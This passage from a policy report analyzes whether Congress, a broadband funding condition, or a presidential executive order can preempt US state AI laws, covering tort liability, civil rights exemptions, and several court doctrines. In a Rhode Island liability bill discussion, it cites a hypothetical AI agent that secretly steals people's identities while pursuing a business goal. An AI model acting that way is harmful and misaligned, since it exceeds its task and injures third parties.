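Illinois has also amended the act to cover AI explicitly. Since January 1, 2026, an employer violates it by using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring, by using ZIP codes as a proxy for race or another protected characteristic, or by failing to notify workers that it uses AI for such decisions. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *Congress attempts to standardize AI rules, but legal challenges remain* (2025) interprets the exemption as designed to preserve general civil rights law, but expects the moratorium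 to cover any special rights or duties concerning AI. On that reading, the applicant would have kept her general claim but lost the explicit rule about ZIP codes. Losing the notice requirement might matter more, because a person who never learns that software ranked her is unlikely to sue.

Colorado's AI law would have been unenforceable on either reading. As enacted in 2024, it requires companies that develop or use "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A company that follows the law's detailed procedures is presumed to have taken such care. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, so it gives rejected applicants no new right to sue. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, the AI company xAI sued to block the law, the Justice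 Department intervened, and enforcement went on hold in April. State legislators have since taken up another AI bill.

### Is general law enough?

Lyons thinks Colorado's approach is a mistake because special liability for AI will discourage companies from using it even where it would reduce human bias, and because large companies can afford the audits and lawyers more easily than small ones. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, makes a broader case against technology-specific laws in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). He writes that people have repeatedly marveled at inventions, from the printing press to ChatGPT, then feared them, then legislated. He argues that legislators can't foresee how a technology will develop, and that the largest companies help write rules that then become hard to change. He would rather let judges extend the existing law of tort, contract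 and fraud one case at a time.

Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, opposed broad preemption at the September hearing. In *Written Testimony of Professor Neil Richards* (2025), which drew on research with Woodrow Hartzog and Ryan Durrie, he argued that because companies are building AI into nearly every computer system, banning states from regulating AI would amount to banning them from regulating most of what people do with computers. His examples of useful state laws were mostly technology-specific, such as requirements to notify people of data breaches or to get consent for facial recognition. When Issa asked whether a clear exception for common law would let states protect their citizens, Richards replied that states should also be able to experiment with their own laws.

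Frazier (2025), in *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, wanted the federal government alone to govern the development of advanced AI models, and states to govern how people use them and police "unfair and deceptive practices". He argued that developers can't afford to train a separate model for each state, so one state's training rules in effect apply nationwide. Tort law does not fit this division well. If the patient with the missed tumor wins, the developer may have to retrain its program, and it is very unlikely to do so for only one state. Frazier's argument against state rules on development therefore also applies to some of the lawsuits that supporters of the moratorium promised to preserve.

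Frazier had already expressed doubts about relying on those lawsuits. In *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, he discussed Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot. She alleged negligence, defective design and deceptive practices, and a federal judge had let the case proceed. Frazier considered such suits "unquestionably warranted", but thought it was too early to make tort law the main way of governing AI, because judges lack technical expertise and nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care. The day before the article appeared, he and Thierer had updated a guide to the moratorium that listed common-law remedies among the protections that would remain. The two positions are compatible, but the guide is less reassuring given Frazier's doubts that courts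 are ready to apply those remedies.

Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, replied that uncertainty is a reason to rely on liability. A regulator has to decide in advance how dangerous AI is, whereas a court can wait until someone is hurt and make the company pay for the actual harm. But he thinks negligence law examines too little of a defendant's conduct. After a car accident, a court considers whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk. He similarly expects courts to consider only whether AI developers followed established safety practices, not whether they should have built the system at all.

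Weil therefore helped design a Rhode Island bill under which victims would not have to prove that an AI developer was careless. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable business, and it secretly steals people's identities. The developer would be liable if the same conduct by a human would be a tort and neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended or could have foreseen it. Frazier objected that even a very careful developer could be liable. The moratorium would have blocked the bill, because the bill applies only to AI and so falls outside the exemption. Weil wrote that the moratorium would leave "no accountability at all", which is true only if the exemption also failed to protect ordinary negligence suits.

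The case for relying on general law also depends on whether the exemption works. Dickinson and Lyons argue that states don't need AI-specific rules because people can already sue for fraud, negligence or discrimination. That argument supports a moratorium only if the exemption preserves those suits. If the moratorium blocks them along with the AI-specific rules, the argument becomes a reason to oppose the moratorium. Even an exemption that worked would have been hard to use. Richards warned at the hearing that technology companies could raise preemption as a defense in every case, and a family suing over a child's death would have to litigate that question before reaching the facts.

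Some laws that help enforce general law against AI also mention AI. Lyons praises a Utah statute that stops companies from escaping consumer protection law by blaming their AI. But the statute also makes some businesses disclose when a customer is dealing with generative AI, and Cantwell listed the statute among the laws the moratorium would preempt. Judge-made law could have the same problem. If a state supreme court ruled that developers of medical AI must test their programs on a representative group of patients, it would be extending negligence law in the way Dickinson recommends. The next developer to be sued could then argue that this duty applies only to AI and is therefore not generally applicable.

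## Whether a funding condition or an executive order could displace state law

The exemption's scope matters only if the ban it limits is valid. The constitutional questions differ for the House's direct ban, the Senate's condition on broadband money, and President Trump's later attempt to impose a similar condition by executive order, without a new statute.

### Can Congress order states not to regulate AI?

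Ellen Goodman (2025), a professor at Rutgers Law School, argued in *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Over-Broad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional* that the House version violated the anti-commandeering doctrine. Under that doctrine, Congress can regulate people and companies but may not order states to enact laws or to refrain from enacting them.

Goodman's main precedent was *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which the Supreme Court struck down a 1992 statute that barred most states from authorizing sports betting. The case arose after New Jersey tried to legalize it. The statute dictated what state law could permit, but Congress had not made sports betting itself a federal crime. Goodman thought the moratorium had the same flaw, because Congress had made almost no rules of its own for AI.

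The Airline Deregulation Act is the main obstacle to this argument, because Congress gave up most of its own control over airfares and routes while barring states from regulating them. In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) cited the act as evidence that Congress may deregulate an industry and stop states from regulating it themselves.

In *Murphy*, the Court explained why the Airline Deregulation Act was valid even though its ban is worded as an order to the states. The Court said that the wording is not decisive and that the test is whether the ban is best read as regulating private actors. The act gives airlines a federal right to set their own fares and routes, subject only to federal limits. The betting statute at issue in *Murphy* gave nobody a right to take bets, so the Court could read it only as a command to the states.

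The moratorium would probably have passed this test, because a court could read it as giving companies a federal right to build and use AI for ten years without state interference. Goodman could reply that federal law still limited airlines in many ways but hardly limits AI companies. But federal laws on fraud, discrimination and copyright apply to them, and the Court didn't say how much federal regulation has to remain.

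Her argument about breadth was stronger. Bullock similarly noted that the airline act left states free to license pilots, zone airports and set liability for damaged luggage, whereas the moratorium resembled a ban on all state regulation of airplanes. Such breadth is a good reason for Congress to reject a moratorium, but the test in *Murphy* does not depend on how much state law a ban displaces.

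Goodman's argument works best for laws about a state's own government. She mentioned a Texas bill that would make state agencies tell people when they are dealing with AI. If the moratorium blocked such a law, no company would gain a right, and Congress would be telling Texas how to run its agencies. A court might avoid the problem by reading the moratorium more narrowly. In *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004), the Court refused to read a federal telecommunications law as limiting a state's power over its own cities, because Congress had not clearly said so.

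Goodman also questioned whether Congress has power over AI that never crosses a state line, such as a Tennessee company's software for Tennessee schools. This objection is weaker. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Court let Congress ban marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use, because such growing as a whole affects a national market.

### The Senate's offer of broadband money

The Senate redraft largely avoided the commandeering problem because a state could refuse the money. Congress has more freedom under the Spending Clause, but not unlimited freedom. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. Lawyers usually draw five limits from the decision:

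- The spending must serve the general welfare.
- Congress must state the condition unambiguously, so that states know what they are accepting.
- The condition must relate to the federal interest in the program.
- It must not require states to do anything unconstitutional.
- It must not be so coercive that pressure turns into compulsion.

The Court first struck down a condition as coercive in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). Under the Affordable Care Act, a state that refused to expand Medicaid, the health insurance program for people with low incomes, risked losing all its existing Medicaid money, which was over 10% of an average state's budget. In *Dole*, South Dakota had risked less than half of 1% of its budget. Chief Justice Roberts called the threat to Medicaid money "a gun to the head". He also objected that the expansion was really a new program, and that states could not have foreseen when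 they joined Medicaid that Congress would attach such a program to money they already depended on.

The Senate text would have met most of the *Dole* limits with little difficulty. Courts rarely question Congress's view of the general welfare, and the Constitution doesn't require states to regulate AI. The link between AI and broadband is loose, but the Senate strengthened it by adding AI infrastructure to the permitted uses of BEAD money. Notice and coercion were harder to assess because lawyers disagreed about how much money a state would risk.

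Supporters said the condition covered only the new $500 million, because it applied to money the government "obligated", or legally committed, after the bill became law, and the original $42.45 billion was already obligated. Stephanie Weiner (2025) doubted this in *Senate May Force States to Choose Between AI Oversight and Universal Broadband*. She was a fellow at Georgetown's Institute for Technology Law & Policy and had been chief counsel at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD. If the drafters had meant only the new money, she wrote, they could have referred to the subsection that provided it. Instead, they made states certify compliance in all their BEAD reports and let NTIA take back funding from a state that did not.

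Arnold and Bullock accepted that the condition applied only to new commitments, but they found a threat to earlier funding in a separate clause, which let the Commerce Department withdraw "grant funds" from any state that broke the moratorium's terms, no matter when the state had received them. A state that took a share of the $500 million and later violated the moratorium, even by accident, could therefore lose its whole BEAD award. Refusing the new money also carried some risk. If the department withdrew a state's original award for another reason, such as wasteful spending, the state would have to accept the moratorium to get the award back. A document on the Senate Commerce Committee's website applied this to Utah's $317 million. If Utah rejected the new terms, the money could go only to states that had promised to pause AI regulation.

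The amount of money at risk differs greatly between these readings. Divided among 56 states and territories, $500 million is about $9 million each, while Texas alone was originally allocated $3.3 billion. If only the new money was at risk, states could easily refuse the offer, and it raised no serious question of coercion.

Even under the wider reading, the funding condition would not clearly have met the standard for coercion in *NFIB*. West Virginia, a poor, mostly rural state, had an original allocation of about $1.2 billion, or roughly 6% of one year's state budget. BEAD money also comes once, while Medicaid money comes every year. The states' better argument would have been that Congress was changing the terms of money they had already accepted. They had signed grant agreements with no mention of AI and had spent years planning networks around them.

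The uncertainty would probably have helped the states in court. Since *Pennhurst v. Halderman* (1981), the Supreme Court has applied a clear-statement rule to federal grants, under which a condition binds a state only if Congress sets it out plainly. The Senate text did not plainly put the original $42.45 billion at risk in a state that refused the new money. That argument is weaker for a state that accepted it, because Arnold and Bullock's reading of the withdrawal clause follows the clause's wording closely.

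The clear-statement rule could have affected the exemption too. A governor deciding whether to take the money would have needed to know whether the state was giving up only its AI-specific laws or also negligence and civil rights suits that involve AI. Because the text left this unclear, a court might have read "generally applicable" more broadly in a grant condition than in the House's direct ban. But *Bennett v. Kentucky Department of Education* (1985) limits this argument, because the Court held that Congress doesn't have to settle in advance every question about how a condition applies.

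Arnold and Bullock thought that AI companies, and not only the Commerce Department, could probably have enforced the condition. The Senate text provided that no participating state "may enforce" AI laws, wording much like the airline act's, and in *Morales* the Supreme Court had let airlines sue under that act. If Arnold and Bullock were right, the condition would have worked like a direct ban in every state that took the money. The later case *Armstrong v. Exceptional Child Center* (2015) makes this doubtful. The Court refused to let care providers sue Idaho for violating a Medicaid condition, partly because Congress had provided a different remedy, cutting off the state's funds, which the Senate text also provided.

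### The executive order and the unspent $21 billion

In June 2025, while the Senate was debating the moratorium, NTIA restructured BEAD. It dropped the program's preference for fiber-optic cable, which made networks cheaper to build, and withdrew approval for spending on anything else, such as computer classes. This left an estimated $21 billion unspent. In section 5(a) of the executive order, Trump directed the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for non-deployment funds, the money not needed for building networks, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law" (quoted in POTs and PANs' *BEAD Non-deployment Complications*). The department was to draw up the list of onerous laws.

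In section 5(b), Trump told every federal agency to consider withholding other grants from such states. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, noted that agencies have discretion over more than a quarter of the roughly $1 trillion in grants that state and local governments receive each year. He thought most of those grants would be safe from being withheld because Congress hadn't expected agencies to use them against AI laws, though this would vary by grant.

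Unlike the Senate, Trump had to find authority for the BEAD condition in the 2021 statute that created the program. Brian McGrail (2026) argued in *The AI Preemption Executive Order’s BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles* that the statute doesn't provide that authority. McGrail is senior counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, and advised the deputy commerce secretary under President Biden.

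The statute sets each state's share by a formula based on how many homes and businesses lack good internet service. NTIA then reviews the state's spending plan. It must decide whether "the use of funds proposed" is in the public interest, serves the statute's purposes and fits one of six categories, such as building networks or mapping coverage. If a state doesn't use its share, NTIA must redistribute the money by the same formula.

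The administration argues that people need fast connections partly to use AI, so a state that hinders AI also undermines its new networks. McGrail replied that the statute lets NTIA judge a state's spending plan, not the rest of its laws. If NTIA could deny a state its share because of an unrelated policy, Congress would have had little reason to set the shares by formula. The argument also has no obvious limit, since NTIA could use it to punish a state for strict cryptocurrency laws.

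McGrail thought the states should win even if a court found the statute ambiguous, because both the clear-statement rule for grants and the major questions doctrine would favor them. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political significance. McGrail acknowledged that courts have mostly applied this doctrine to regulations, but his reading of the statute is persuasive without it.

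McGrail was less convinced that the order is coercive. He calculated that West Virginia's share of the non-deployment money is about 2.8% of the state's $20.4 billion budget, far below the 10% at stake in *NFIB*. Bullock thought the plan was arguably coercive but gave no comparable figures, and McGrail's are hard to rebut.

The states' bigger problem would be getting a court to hear their case. Congress exempted NTIA's decisions on BEAD from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency. It also required challenges to go to a single court in Washington, which must uphold NTIA's decision unless it finds corruption, fraud or similar misconduct. States could argue that these limits do not cover decisions beyond NTIA's powers, but McGrail noted that the Supreme Court was skeptical of a similar argument in *NRC v. Texas* (2025). Judges are more reluctant to refuse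 to hear constitutional claims, so the states might do better to argue that they had no clear notice of the condition. That argument depends on almost the same reading of the statute as the argument that NTIA exceeded its powers.

Bullock found some encouragement for the states in a November 2025 ruling by a federal judge in Rhode Island. The judge ruled that the Transportation Department had exceeded its authority and violated the Spending Clause by requiring grant recipients to help enforce federal immigration law. But BEAD's limits on lawsuits did not apply in that case, and Bullock concluded that nobody knew how a BEAD case would end.

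The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to announce the conditions for the remaining money. In June, NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, was still promising Congress guidance "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) reported that NTIA said on September 3 it would spend some of the money on homes and businesses that earlier rounds had missed, but left other uses to "subsequent guidance". At the end of September, six senators from both parties were still pressing for the guidance (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026), and states without any AI laws were also waiting for the money.

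Bullock thought the prospect of waiting years for money might discourage some states from passing AI laws, even if those states would eventually win in court. He quoted Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who had warned during the moratorium debate that small conservative states needed BEAD money, while California and New York could "afford to take a pass".

A dispute about other BEAD conditions may reach a court sooner. Broadband Breakfast reported Roth's announcement that states taking the money must exempt participating internet providers from price regulation and net neutrality rules, which require providers to treat all internet traffic equally. Weiner said in ILSR's *Withholding BEAD Funds Because of State Affordability Laws On Shaky Legal Ground* that NTIA has wide discretion over grant terms but "must have legal authority to impose those conditions". In November 2026, California accepted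 its BEAD money but said it still wanted to enforce its net neutrality rules (Neenan 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). NTIA did not change its position, and $1.4 billion was at stake (Neenan 2026, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*). If a court decided that NTIA can't make states give up their broadband rules, a condition about AI would be even harder to defend. A win for NTIA would be weaker evidence that an AI condition is lawful, because price and net neutrality rules at least concern the networks that BEAD pays for.

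### Other routes in the executive order

Bullock stressed that the executive order does not preempt any state law and contains no claim that it does. The Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, but not to a president's instructions. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Texas did not have to obey President George W. Bush's instruction that state courts comply with an international court's ruling about foreign prisoners. Federal regulations can preempt state law, but only if Congress has given the agency power to make them. Apart from the funding conditions, then, Trump could only direct federal officials to use powers they already had.

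#### Justice Department lawsuits

In section 3 of the executive order, Trump directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. One suggested ground was the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that courts infer from Congress's power over commerce and use to limit state burdens on interstate trade. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had promoted this argument, relying on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). In that case, the Supreme Court held that a state law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike is still invalid if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

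Bullock considered the dormant Commerce Clause argument weak because of *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, and almost all the affected farms were in other states. The Court upheld the ban, emphasizing in its main opinion that the dormant Commerce Clause mainly bars discrimination against out-of-state businesses. Bullock may have overstated the decision's importance, since six justices would still let courts weigh a law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits. But challengers would find it hard to show that a law like SB 53 fails that test because, according to Bullock, leading developers already publish the kind of safety plans it requires.

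The Justice Department's interventions in 2026 did little to test the theory. It joined xAI's suit against Colorado's AI law, and in August it filed a statement in xAI's First Amendment challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that "nudify" pictures of people. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department warned heavy state rules could slow the AI industry and pointed out that Minnesota's law goes further than federal law, but took no position on whether the judge should block it. States may usually go further than federal law unless Congress intended otherwise, so that point alone would not defeat the ban.

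#### The Federal Trade Commission's statement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. In section 7 of his executive order, Trump directed it to explain when that ban preempts state laws that make companies alter the "truthful outputs" of AI. The FTC proposed a policy statement on July 1, 2026, and appears not to have adopted a final version by early December.

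The FTC (2026) argued that users expect an AI system to aim for accuracy. If a state law against algorithmic discrimination leads a company to steer the system toward some other goal without telling users, the FTC reasoned, the company deceives them, which federal law forbids. The agency concluded that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

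A conflict between federal and state law is hard to find. The FTC's draft, reprinted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), acknowledges that a company may avoid deceiving anyone by truthfully describing what its model aims to do. A company that did so could obey both laws. Bullock had also pointed out that Colorado's original law banned only discrimination that was already unlawful and did not require any false output. Colorado had revised that law by the time the FTC published its proposal.

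Courts are also unlikely to defer to the FTC on preemption. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to the FDA's view that its drug labeling rules preempted injury suits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, argued in a joint comment with other organizations that the FTC can't preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) was more sympathetic to the proposal, agreeing that people should know when a system pursues goals they would not expect, but it argued that other parts departed from the FTC's established approach. A policy statement can still matter, because a company fighting a state law could cite it in court.

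#### A federal disclosure rule or a new statute

In section 6 of his executive order, Trump asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt laws like SB 53. The FCC would need authority from Congress to do this, but the Communications Act gives it power over telecommunications services, and AI is not one. Bullock cited Lawrence Spiwak, who strongly supports preemption but thinks it "highly unlikely" that the FCC would succeed.

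Only Congress could supply the missing authority, and in section 8 of the order Trump asked his advisers to draft legislation that would do so. The draft was not to preempt otherwise lawful state protections for children, state rules on data centers (except general permitting reforms), or state rules on state governments' own use of AI. The last exemption would avoid the difficulty Goodman had with the Texas bill.

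These exemptions limit only the recommendation to Congress. Bullock noted that the order does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law, or an agency from withholding a grant because of one. He thought officials might choose to leave such laws alone, but doubted they could do so in every case, because states could rewrite many of the laws the White House dislikes as measures to protect children.
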